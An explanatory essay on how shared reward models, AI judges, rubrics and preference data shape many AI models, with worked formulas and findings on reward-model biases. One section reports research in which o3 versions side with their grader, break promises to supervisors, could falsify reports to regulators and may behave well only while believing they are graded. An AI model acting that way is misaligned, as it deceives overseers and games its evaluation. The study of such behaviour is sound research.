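A group can also use advice without letting anyone copy it. Buechel and colleagues cite a 1982 result by Nitzan and Paroush on how much weight a group should give to independent opinions of different accuracy. The best weight for each opinion is the logarithm of its odds of being right. For an advisor who is right 70% of the time, among voters who are right 60% of the time, that is

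ln(0.7/0.3) / ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 2.1

So the 101 voters should count the advisor's opinion as about two extra votes and still each vote on their own opinion. If 20 of them copy the advisor instead, the group counts the advisor's opinion 20 times and leaves out the opinions of those 20 voters.

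## How can one reward model, rubric or judge shape many AI models?

When 20 of 101 voters copy an advisor, the other 81 can still outvote them. But if a developer trains a model with a single evaluator, that evaluator's scores alone determine which answers become more likely. Several developers can also download the same evaluator, and its scores then affect all their models. How much this matters depends on how strongly the scores change a model and how many developers use the same evaluators.

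### From choices to scores

Developers fit a reward model's scores to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the chance that people prefer A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. It gives the 73% mentioned earlier for a lead of one point, and 88% for a lead of two. A developer fits the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the choices in the preference data as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 people chose A, the best-fitting lead for A is ln(73/27), or about one point.

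Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. That difference depends on how many people preferred A, not on how strongly they preferred it.

### From scores to a trained model

Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of writing answer y to some request, and π(y) the trained model's probability. In the textbook version of training, the developer looks for the π that maximizes

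Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where each sum covers all possible answers. The first sum is the average score. The second is zero if the model has not changed, and it grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The number β sets the size of this penalty.

To find the best π, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

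r(y) = β ln[π*(y) / π₀(y)] + β ln Z

Substituting this for r(y) in the objective cancels the π₀ terms and leaves

β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π*(y)]

The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best solution. Ideal training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

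Suppose a model can write only two poems about the goldfish, A and B, and A scores one point more because 73% of people prefer it. The table shows how often the trained model would write A.

| β | Factor by which A's odds grow | A's share, starting from 50% | A's share, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | Over 99.99% | 99.96% |

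If the model starts out equally likely to write poem A or poem B, a β of 1 makes it write A as often as people choose A. With a β of 0.1, it almost never writes B, although 27% of people preferred B. Users can therefore end up seeing almost only what a moderate majority of annotators preferred. The result also depends on the starting model, because a poem that it has no chance of writing will still have none after training, whatever its score.

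Leads can be much larger than one point. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon researchers trained an openly available model. They used a reward model to score pairs of answers from Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers. The chosen answers scored about five points higher on average than the rejected ones. A five-point lead multiplies the odds by about 150 even when β is 1.

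Real training may not reach this ideal. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, drops the penalty and describes this as common practice. Without a penalty, the optimal model would write only the top-scoring answer, but small updates and a limited number of training steps can keep a model from getting that far. The exp(r/β) result therefore shows how strong an evaluator's influence could be, but it doesn't predict what a particular model will do.

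The same algebra explains why preference data can serve as an evaluator without a reward model. The rearranged equation expresses an answer's score in terms of the AI model's probabilities. If a developer substitutes that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, the Z terms cancel because both answers respond to the same request. The developer can then fit the AI model directly to the recorded choices. This method is called direct preference optimization (DPO), and developers who use it with the same data are in effect sharing an evaluator.

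### How a rubric becomes a score

A rubric contains several criteria, but training needs a single score for each answer. In one training stage, Chang and colleagues gave an answer a positive reward only if it met every criterion. Code checked mechanical criteria, such as the number of paragraphs, and an AI judge checked the rest.

Suppose a user mentions a shellfish allergy and later asks for a dinner suggestion that is exactly three paragraphs long and uses the word "therefore" once. The rubric has three criteria, and the model writes four answers.

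| Answer | Three paragraphs (code) | "Therefore" once (code) | No shellfish (AI judge) | Score if all must be met | Score as share met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lentil curry, as requested | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Lentil curry, no "therefore" | Yes | No | Yes | 0 | 0.67 |
| Prawn curry, correct format | Yes | Yes | No | 0 | 0.67 |
| Prawn curry, one paragraph, no "therefore" | No | No | No | 0 | 0 |

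Olmo 3's training method subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then makes answers with a positive result more likely and the others less likely. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the average is 0.25, so the first answer gets +0.75 and the other three get −0.25 each. If the score is the share of criteria met, the average is 0.58, and the second and third answers become slightly more likely too.

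Both rules penalize an answer as much for leaving out "therefore" as for suggesting prawns despite the allergy. A developer could instead give the allergy criterion eight points out of ten and the other two criteria one point each. The third answer would then score 0.2 and the second 0.9. These weights are the rubric's slant, in the same sense that a proxy advisor has a slant.

The choice of criteria changed how Amazon's model wrote. When the rubrics covered only what an answer must do, its responses shortened during training from about 5,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 3,600. When the researchers added optional criteria, bringing the total to around ten per request, the model began to write long, redundant answers aimed at covering as many criteria as possible.

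An AI model also helped write these rubrics. The researchers started with a handwritten list of single instructions. Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, combined them into sets of two to six and wrote the code that checks each one.

### AI judges as labellers and graders

An AI judge can label preference data before training or grade answers during training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open Swiss model, describes both. To create the preference data, the developers had 24 models answer the same requests and Qwen3-235B rate each answer from one to five for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. Each rating was an average weighted by the probability Qwen3-235B gave each score, so 30% on a five, 60% on a four and 10% on a three produced a 4.2. The developers averaged the four ratings and paired the best answer to each request with the worst. This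 produced 245,898 preference pairs without a human choosing between answers.

The developers then had a smaller Qwen model judge answers live. Apertus 1.5 wrote 8 or 12 answers to each request, depending on its size, and the judge picked the best and worst. It rated only helpfulness, because the four ratings were highly correlated. Across both sizes of Apertus 1.5, it graded about 4.9 million answers in two runs of under 12 hours each.

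In the smaller model, training on the ready-made pairs left the score on a standard instruction-following test unchanged at about 80%. Training with the live judge raised it to 86%, as much as training with code that checked the instructions directly. In the larger model, the preference stage increased the length of answers from 253 to 495 tokens and the score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, from 25.9 to 59.4. An AI judge also grades AlpacaEval, so part of that gain may only reflect similarities in how the two judges grade.

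A judge can also influence which questions a model is trained on. For a training stage on web research, Chang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B grade eight attempts at each question. They kept only the questions where it marked one to three attempts correct, because training relies on differences in score between answers to the same question. After this and another filter, about 2,200 of 36,614 questions remained. The same judge then graded the model's answers to them.

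### Shared reward models and preference data

Skywork-Reward-V2 is a family of reward models that anyone can download. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that all the standard versions learned from the same 26 million preference pairs. Amazon used one version in the last stage of training Rufus-Air, whose score on a creative writing test rose from 38.6% to 53.0%. *Apertus* (2025) describes how the developers of the first Apertus model used another version for ordinary topics. The two versions build on different language models but share the same preference data.

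Both developers limited Skywork's influence. Amazon put this stage last, partly to give its model less time to learn to exploit the reward model's flaws, and reduced the scores of overlong answers. It also dropped many complex requests because the reward model could not score them reliably. The Apertus developers used a separate AI judge for controversial topics. A year later, they used Qwen judges in preference training for Apertus 1.5, which suggests that changing reward models is not especially hard.

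Researchers use Skywork too. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) uses its scores to rank five answers to each of several thousand requests, and treats that order as the "ground truth". A training method that does well on such data trains models to reproduce Skywork's ranking, which may not match the order people would choose.

Two reward models with different names can also rest on much the same judgments. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examines five reward models. The most downloaded of them was an earlier Skywork model. Another, INF-ORM, was trained on data derived from Skywork's 80,000 preference pairs, and OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled how much better the preferred answer was. A developer who replaced Skywork with INF-ORM to get a second opinion would get one that is less independent than they might expect from the names.

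Preference data also passes directly between developers. For each request in Olmo 3's data, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. No judge compared the two answers, because the developers assumed the larger model's would be better. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that another group trained on this published data. The Apertus 1.5 developers took requests from an Olmo 3 dataset but discarded its answers and labels.

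UltraFeedback, a dataset from 2023, shows that criteria can stay in use after the original scores are dropped. GPT-4 scored the dataset's answers for four qualities, and Qwen3-235B later rated the same four for Apertus 1.5. Of Olmo 3's 200,000 requests, 32,778 came from UltraFeedback, but new answers were written for them. Neither project used GPT-4's original judgments.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets of human judgments supply about 50,000 of the 82,000 pairs used to train the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025). *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) also trains its reward model on the newest of these datasets, HelpSteer3, along with safety data and votes from Arena. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses that mixture. These are all NVIDIA models, so they show reuse within one company rather than one evaluator spreading across the industry.

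### Qwen in most of the reports

The most widely shared component in these reports is the Qwen family of models.

| Report | Where the evaluation came from |
|---|---|
| *Apertus* | Skywork reward model; Qwen3-32B as judge on controversial topics |
| *Olmo 3* | Qwen3-32B as judge for chat; preference pairs written by two Qwen3 models |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Reward model built from Qwen3-235B |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | Reward model trained on HelpSteer and in-house data |
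| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | Reward model built from Qwen3-235B |
| Chang and colleagues | Skywork reward model built on Qwen3-8B; Qwen3-32B as judge for web research |
| *Instella-MoE Technical Report* | Olmo 3's preference pairs, written by two Qwen3 models |
| *Apertus 1.5* | Qwen3-235B as labeller; a smaller Qwen model as live judge |

Qwen models were used in the evaluation in seven of the eight reports, which come from five developers. This figure isn't comparable to ISS's 48% market share, because the reports are not a random sample and come from developers who publish their methods and prefer components they can download.

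Developers who use Qwen may also get different judgments from it. NVIDIA retrained Qwen3-235B on its own preference data before using it as a reward model, and the Apertus developers instructed Qwen3-32B to apply the Swiss AI Charter, a list of eleven principles. Like a custom voting policy, the charter settles some cases, but Qwen's own judgment still matters where the charter is vague.

Judges do not grade every answer in training. In Olmo 3's final training stage, Qwen3-32B graded answers to about 20% of the requests for the reasoning model and 29% for the ordinary chat model. The rest, which covered mathematics, programming and precise instructions, were checked by code or against known answers. The corresponding stage of Apertus 1.5 used no judge. Shared judges have the most influence over open-ended answers, where people are also most likely to disagree about what is good.

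The Apertus 1.5 developers also tested letting their model critique its own answers against the charter. With self-critique, the model followed the charter better, winning 73.2% of comparisons versus 67.4% with Qwen's critiques. But it lost about 3% on mathematics, so the developers chose Qwen, although they could have done without an outside judge.

### Shared criteria, annotation firms and leaderboards

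Some developers have written criteria in common. Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 both learned to follow instructions by training on overlapping public collections of rules that code can check, such as length limits or required words. Requests with such rules made up 29% of the final training stage for Olmo 3's reasoning model and 23% of the corresponding stage for Apertus 1.5. But rules about format are less contentious than rules about what an AI should say on abortion or immigration.

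Instructions for different AI judges can also share wording. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reproduces the instructions for RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, and *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) reproduces those for Arena-Hard, a test of chatbots. Both begin "Please act as an impartial judge" and continue in nearly the same words. But the RewardBench 2 criteria include depth, creativity and level of detail, while the Arena-Hard criteria include helpfulness, relevance and concision. A judge might therefore rate a long, thorough answer highly under the RewardBench 2 instructions but poorly under Arena-Hard's.

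Annotation firms, which hire people to compare answers, are another possible link between models. Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000, in which the client and firm discard much of the early work while they settle what they want. These firms have limited capacity and favour well-known clients with large budgets, so the same firm could easily serve several leading laboratories, though Lambert does not say which firms work for which laboratories. A shared firm would apply different instructions for each client, but its annotators might bring the same habits to all of them.

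Leaderboards can influence which evaluators people use and which ones researchers study. Two of the five reward models in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* led the RewardBench leaderboard when they came out. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which found that reward models lean towards secular values and confident, wordy answers, used that leaderboard to help choose which models to study.

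Tests and leaderboards can also help a developer choose between versions of its own model. Olmo 3's developers selected versions using a set of tests that included AlpacaEval, along with their own impressions of the answers. But they released Olmo 3.1 even though its AlpacaEval score had fallen from 74.2 to 69.1, because its scores in mathematics and instruction following had risen.

Developers also pay for human comparisons of their models. According to Lambert, Arena's annualized revenue reached about $100 million within about eight months of it starting to sell these comparisons to companies as a service. The revenue shows strong demand for one organization's comparisons, but it doesn't show how much they affect which models companies release.

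### What the largest laboratories keep private

The models most people use are less well documented than some others. Lambert describes the industry's training on human preferences as closed, and calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of the later stages of training. Contracts often restrict laboratories from publishing the data they have bought. OpenAI removed the InstructGPT labelling instructions it had once published, and Lambert had to recover a copy. As a result, outsiders generally can't tell which reward models, judges, rubrics and annotation firms shaped a given version of ChatGPT or Claude.

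The largest laboratories appear to use their own evaluators. Anthropic built its own interface for comparing answers when it developed the early Claude models, and OpenAI has shown ChatGPT users pairs of answers from different test versions. In 2023, Interconnects asked both companies to give researchers access to their reward models, which would have made little sense if they had been using public ones. The laboratories could still draw on the same annotation firms, Arena votes or other companies' models. Interconnects noted that developers were already using GPT-4 and Claude to rank answers for training.

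If each large laboratory uses its own evaluator, these laboratories may rarely share evaluators the way developers of open models do. Influence could still be concentrated, because a single private evaluator can shape the answers given to every user of a popular chatbot. An open reward model shared by five small developers might reach fewer people.

### Models that act on what the grader wants

An evaluator influences a model through the scores it gives. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's beliefs about its grader can also change its behaviour. The paper studied four unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3, all from one training run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

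A model that tries to please its grader behaves just like one that tries to help its users, as long as the grader rewards what users want. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automated grader favoured one style of Python code and users favoured the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The measure was

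(use of the style when the grader wants it and users don't) − (use of the style when users want it and the grader doesn't)

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. Across 14 coding tests, the average result moved further in the grader's favour as training went on. The same happened when the documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set users against leadership and didn't mention the grader, the results changed much less. The shift towards the grader was clear on some tests and uncertain on others, including one of realistic programming exercises.

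The researchers also tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its task without that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks and leaders who wanted honesty, and the other set swapped the two preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty |
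|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often, nearly 87% of the time, before it read any of the documents. So reading that OpenAI's leaders insisted on honesty made almost no difference when the grader rewarded finishing the task. The model usually kept its promise when it read that the grader rewarded honesty. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

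The exp(r/β) formula doesn't cover this kind of influence. In the experiment, changing the model's beliefs about what the grader would reward was enough to change its behavior, even on something as arbitrary as code style, without any new scores from a grader. Companies similarly designed share plans to fall just under ISS's limits before anyone had voted. If models from several developers had similar beliefs about a well-known evaluator, they might all adjust to it, even on questions it had never scored, though the study didn't test this.

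The evidence on how this tendency grows comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The grader in the documents checked code, so the results may not carry over to reward models that learned from human preferences. Training on invented documents could also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend. However, they found the same tendency in a different OpenAI model that had learned to cheat on programming tests. It sided with the grader far more than the original did, and the average gap on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

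Højmark and colleagues also warn that a model of this kind may behave well only while it believes it is being graded. An evaluator could then have a great deal of influence over the model in training and tests, but much less once people are using it.

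## Whose preferences do reward models and AI judges reflect?

A reward model's scores depend on the annotators who compared the answers, the people who told them what to look for, and the language model from which the developer built the reward model. An AI judge may involve no annotators.

### Annotators and their instructions

For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers set the standard themselves. They wrote the annotators' instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, quotes their statement that they were "aligning to our preferences". (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model fitted to people's choices.)

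In a 2022 project, Anthropic gave its annotators more freedom than OpenAI gave its own, letting them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. It chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with AI models, removed a few whose work was very poor, and discussed hard cases with the rest on Slack. Anthropic's data therefore probably contain more of the annotators' own views than OpenAI's do.

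A reward model does not reproduce every choice in its data either. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) tested a small open reward model on 160,800 pairs of answers from Anthropic's project that its developers had used to train it. In 26% of the pairs, the model gave the higher score to the answer that the annotator had rejected. An earlier version, not trained on these pairs, did so in 43%.

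Some of these failures may be annotators' mistakes. Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo label the pairs. Its labels matched the annotators' on 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model got right, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong. The annotators may have been careless with the pairs in the second group, or GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model may have judged "helpful" and "harmless" by similar standards that differed from the annotators'. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations.

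### Matching opinion surveys

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined which Americans' opinions reward models match. Each of seven open reward models scored every possible answer to 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys. Elle converted the scores into percentages with the exponential formula that links scores to choices in the Bradley–Terry model, then compared the percentages with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

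The models' rankings of the groups were similar, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models matched people from the South and people with less formal education best. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high, while people with more extreme political views ranked low.

However, the measure depends on how widely a model spreads its scores. Suppose people split 60–40 on a question with two answers. A reward model that scores the popular answer 0.1 points higher yields a 52–48 split, which Elle's measure counts as a 0.92 match. A model that scores the same answer five points higher yields a 99–1 split, a match of only 0.61. Both models favour the same answer, and a developer could offset the difference by changing β, the penalty on moving away from the starting model.

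A model with closely spaced scores will therefore match any group whose opinions are evenly divided, whatever those opinions are, and will match groups with lopsided views badly. That could explain part of the ranking, including the low match with people at the political extremes. The study is weak evidence that reward models reflect Southern opinions, and its result is somewhat at odds with Ghate and colleagues' finding that reward models lean towards secular values.

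Elle tried to steer the reward models by adding a description of a group to each question, or by telling the model to answer as a member of that group. The effects were tiny, and most models matched the group better without the addition. A developer probably could not have made these reward models represent a different public just by naming it. But Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, and newer models may follow such instructions better.

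The seven models also differed in how they handled stereotypes. One test describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is "unknown" unless the text adds that one of them confessed. On questions like this, two models tended to choose the stereotyped answer and two others tended to choose "unknown", even when the text gave the answer.

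### African American Language

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (also called African American English), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. The study took 1,843 requests from RewardBench, each with a better and a worse answer, and used fixed rules to translate the requests and answers into African American Language. The rules changed grammar, for example by dropping "is", and spelled some words as speakers pronounce them.

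All 17 models picked the better answer less often after translation. The average drop was four percentage points and the largest was seven, and 12 of the drops were statistically significant. In one case, where a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, the reward model scored a refusal higher when the request was in standard English, but scored an answer that revealed the PIN higher when the request was worded "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

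The models also gave translated answers lower scores than the originals, even when the request was in African American Language, so training with these scores would push a chatbot to reply in standard English. Some speakers may not object to that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used it less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

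The size of the bias is uncertain because the translations were not very natural. Speakers who checked the spelling rules gave them 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. A reward model might give awkward spelling a lower score in any dialect. On 2,365 pairs of texts with both versions written by people, nine models scored African American Language higher, six scored standard English higher and two showed no clear difference. But these were mostly tweets, scored without any request, so they are a poor substitute for chatbot answers. The drop in accuracy is more worrying, since speakers of any dialect would want the model to score a better answer higher.

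### The highest- and lowest-scoring words

Opinion surveys and paired texts test only what researchers think to ask about. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies (about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, depending on the model) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

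Two models from the same developer produced quite different rankings. One, built on Google's Gemma, gave its highest scores to variations of "love" and its lowest to words for violence, slurs and the word "blacks". The other, built on Meta's Llama, ranked "freedom" highest. Its lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code, but also to "homosexuals".

A low score for one word is hard to interpret, because few groups of people would be a sensible answer to the question. Christian and colleagues therefore compared the models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users chose between pairs drawn from about 7,500 things, people and concepts. "Black people" ranked roughly 200th among the site's users but 6,591st on average among the models. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that words for minorities appear disproportionately in answers that annotators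 reject as harmful, and that reward models therefore learn to give low scores to the words themselves.

The rank correlation between the models and the site's users averaged 0.29, which means they put about 65% of pairs in the same order. Between two reward models, the correlation was 0.55, or about 78% of pairs. The models were therefore more like each other than like these users, but far from interchangeable. For example, five of them ranked "unconditional love" first, while one ranked "sports bra" first.

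EloEverything's users are volunteers and may not represent anyone else. They also saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, "Which do you rank higher?" The comparison is a good reason to check how reward models treat words for minorities, but 0.29 does not measure how well the models match human values in general.

### Values from pretraining

The same developer trained the "love" and "freedom" models on the same preference data, so the difference must have come from elsewhere. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already learned to predict text in a stage called pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traced the difference to that stage.

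The test used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency, such as "success" and "skills", and communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". The ten reward models scored these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The underlying Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before any training on instructions or preferences.

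The researchers then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. With a different dataset, the gap shrank as they added data, and roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of it. A developer can therefore overcome this inheritance, at least for these two models and one dimension of values.

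Other results suggest that the gap can be harder to remove. Two reward models that another group trained on more than 630,000 preference pairs still differed strikingly, though that group's method preserves more of the original language model. Reward models built on Qwen leaned towards communion even more than those built on Gemma, and still differed from both Gemma- and Llama-based models after training on 100,000 pairs.

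The Qwen result matters because many of the open developers described earlier relied on Qwen. A developer who chooses Qwen for its ability may also be choosing some of its values. Less of Qwen's influence may remain in the Qwen-based Skywork model that Amazon used, because that model's family was trained on 26 million preference pairs. That is about 40 times the 630,000 pairs that still left a striking gap between Llama and Gemma. Scores for one-word answers are also weak evidence of how a reward model would score a paragraph of advice.

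### AI labellers and judges

When an AI model supplies the labels, its values can affect the preference data as well as the reward model's starting point. For Apertus 1.5, people chose the qualities on which Qwen3-235B rated answers, but Qwen's training determined what it treated as helpful or honest. Coyne describes a similar division in Constitutional AI, where a language model applies a list of principles written by people. The principles express the designers' preferences, but the model interprets them using ideas learned from its pretraining text.

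An AI judge may also favour its own answers or similar ones. If used in training, such a judge would reward that similarity and mark down some better answers.

A model that prefers its own answer could be right, so a test for self-preference bias needs a separate standard of quality. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, on which the research group Epoch AI holds AI models to the standards it expects of people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for its employees. If one of these models ranked its own work above an employee's work that met the standard, that would suggest bias.

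### When annotators disagree

Even annotators who represent the public perfectly will disagree, and a reward model has to turn their choices into one ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that, under certain conditions, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average win rate against the others.

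This is because the best-fitting scores give each answer a predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, that equals its win rate in the data. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by average win rate. The paper also adds a small penalty on large scores, which does not change the ranking.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to B and B to C, while 40% prefer B to C and C to A. The table shows how often each answer wins and the best-fitting scores when C's score is set at zero.

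| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | 0 |

A majority prefers A to either alternative, yet B gets the highest score by a small margin. Training can widen that margin. If a model starts out equally likely to write each answer, ideal training with a β of 0.1 makes it write B about 95% of the time.

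B is a reasonable compromise, because every annotator ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. But B wins only because C is in the data. Without C, A would beat B 60–40. Whoever decides which answers annotators compare can therefore change which one wins without changing anybody's preferences.

The theorem assumes that the developer picks pairs at random from a fixed set of answers, collects unlimited data, and can give each answer any score. Real preference data don't meet these conditions. The Apertus 1.5 developers paired the best answer with the worst, and Olmo 3's developers always paired a large model's answer with a small model's. A reward model also has to generalize, because it scores answers that nobody has compared. The theorem explains how pooling can go against a majority, but it doesn't predict how a particular reward model will rank specific answers.

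Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. In the example, the 60% who like A best could claim to prefer C to B. B's average win rate would drop from 0.7 to 0.4, C's would rise to 0.5, and A would win with 0.6. A would win even if only slightly more than a third of its supporters lied. Paid annotators have little to gain from lying, but people who vote on a public website might care more about the result.

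### How strongly people feel

A choice between two answers doesn't show how much the difference matters to the person choosing. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and asks whether they want to hear about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If most users are well off, most will prefer other information, and training will make the chatbot mention the grants less.

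Suppose 80% of students each lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grants, and 20% gain 20 units. The average student gains

0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2

units, but the grants lose 80% of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons alone. It does work in some cases, for instance when people's disagreements follow the same random pattern for every answer.

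Reward models therefore pool preferences differently from the proxy advisor in Câmara and colleagues' model, which gives more weight to clients who care more about their votes. Ignoring how strongly people feel hurts the low-income students, but it also limits the influence of people with extreme views, as Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge.

Pooling can also mix different criteria. In Anthropic's data, some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, but a reward model trained on both sets gets no information about which criterion an annotator used. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set separately and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer.

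| Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Picked the more helpful answer on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model scored the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time, although the annotators judging harmlessness had been asked to reject such answers. It had treated the two criteria as if they were a disagreement about one question. (Some training methods keep such disagreements visible instead of averaging them.)

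### Three readings of the annotator's job

Whether any of this counts as misrepresentation depends on whom the annotators are supposed to represent. Coyne distinguishes three readings of their role. On the extension reading, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. On the evidence reading, they give the designers information about facts or about what a community thinks. On the authority reading, they have some right to decide how the system behaves, because they are a representative sample of the public and the designers have agreed to accept their decisions.

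| Reading | Misrepresentation occurs when | A question Coyne thinks it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Scores depart from what the designers would choose | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about facts | Scores favour false answers, perhaps because annotators lack expertise | Is this dose of medicine correct? |
| Evidence about a community | Scores do not reflect the range of views in that community | Is it offensive to repeat a word from a popular song? |
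| Authority | The annotators are unrepresentative, or the designers overrule them | Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election? |

Whether a finding is a fault can depend on whose preferences the reward model is meant to reflect. If a reward model matches Southerners better than other Americans, that doesn't matter to a company that only wants its own taste applied, but it matters a great deal if the annotators are supposed to speak for the country. The iPhone PIN case is a failure whoever the model is meant to represent, since neither the designers nor the public would want the answer to depend on dialect. A leaning towards "love" or "freedom" that comes from pretraining is also hard to defend, because neither the designers nor the annotators chose it.

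In the Borda example, if annotators are extending the designers' judgment, a 60–40 split suggests that some of them misunderstood it. If they instead have authority, Coyne considers majority rule the natural starting point for settling disagreements, although some philosophers dispute it. By that standard A should win, and a reward model that ranks B first overrules the annotators, even if nobody at the company intended this.

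InstructGPT mostly fits the extension reading, as its researchers said. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 project under the evidence reading, because Anthropic relied on annotators' independent judgment and hoped for a "wisdom of the crowd". That classification is less certain, because Anthropic also said that it mainly wanted to test its training techniques. It may have let annotators define "harmless" because the definition mattered little for that purpose.

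No company in Coyne's examples gives annotators full authority, and doing so would be hard. The company would have to choose annotators at random from the public, stop screening them for agreement and accept results it disliked. Coyne answers that governments also set up agencies that operate independently. But laws often protect those agencies, while a company can usually end such an arrangement when it wants to.

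Mixing the readings also causes problems. Annotators who are told only to prefer "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers may not know whether to apply company policy, their own judgment or the public's. Some will do each, and the reward model will pool the results. Coyne is most concerned about companies that present annotators' choices as independent while selecting and correcting the annotators to suit themselves. The company then appears to share responsibility for its model's output, although it has kept most of the control. Proxy advisors face a similar objection when they write their own policies but present them as investors' combined preferences.

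## Do shared evaluators make AI models more alike?

If several developers train on the same evaluator's scores, its leanings could appear in all their models. This would be an example of the component-sharing hypothesis, which Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Picking on the Same Person*. The hypothesis is that when decision-makers build their systems from the same parts, such as training data or an underlying model, the systems will tend to fail the same people.

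### Shared parts and shared failures

Bommasani and colleagues measure homogenization by counting the people whom every system fails, and comparing that with what chance would produce:

H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

Suppose three employers each use software that rejects 20% of applicants. If their decisions were unrelated, all three would reject the same 0.8% of applicants (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three reject the same 4%, H is 4 / 0.8 = 5. If they use identical software, all three reject the same 20%, and H is 25. H divides by the share expected by chance because inaccurate systems will often fail the same person even when their decisions are unrelated.

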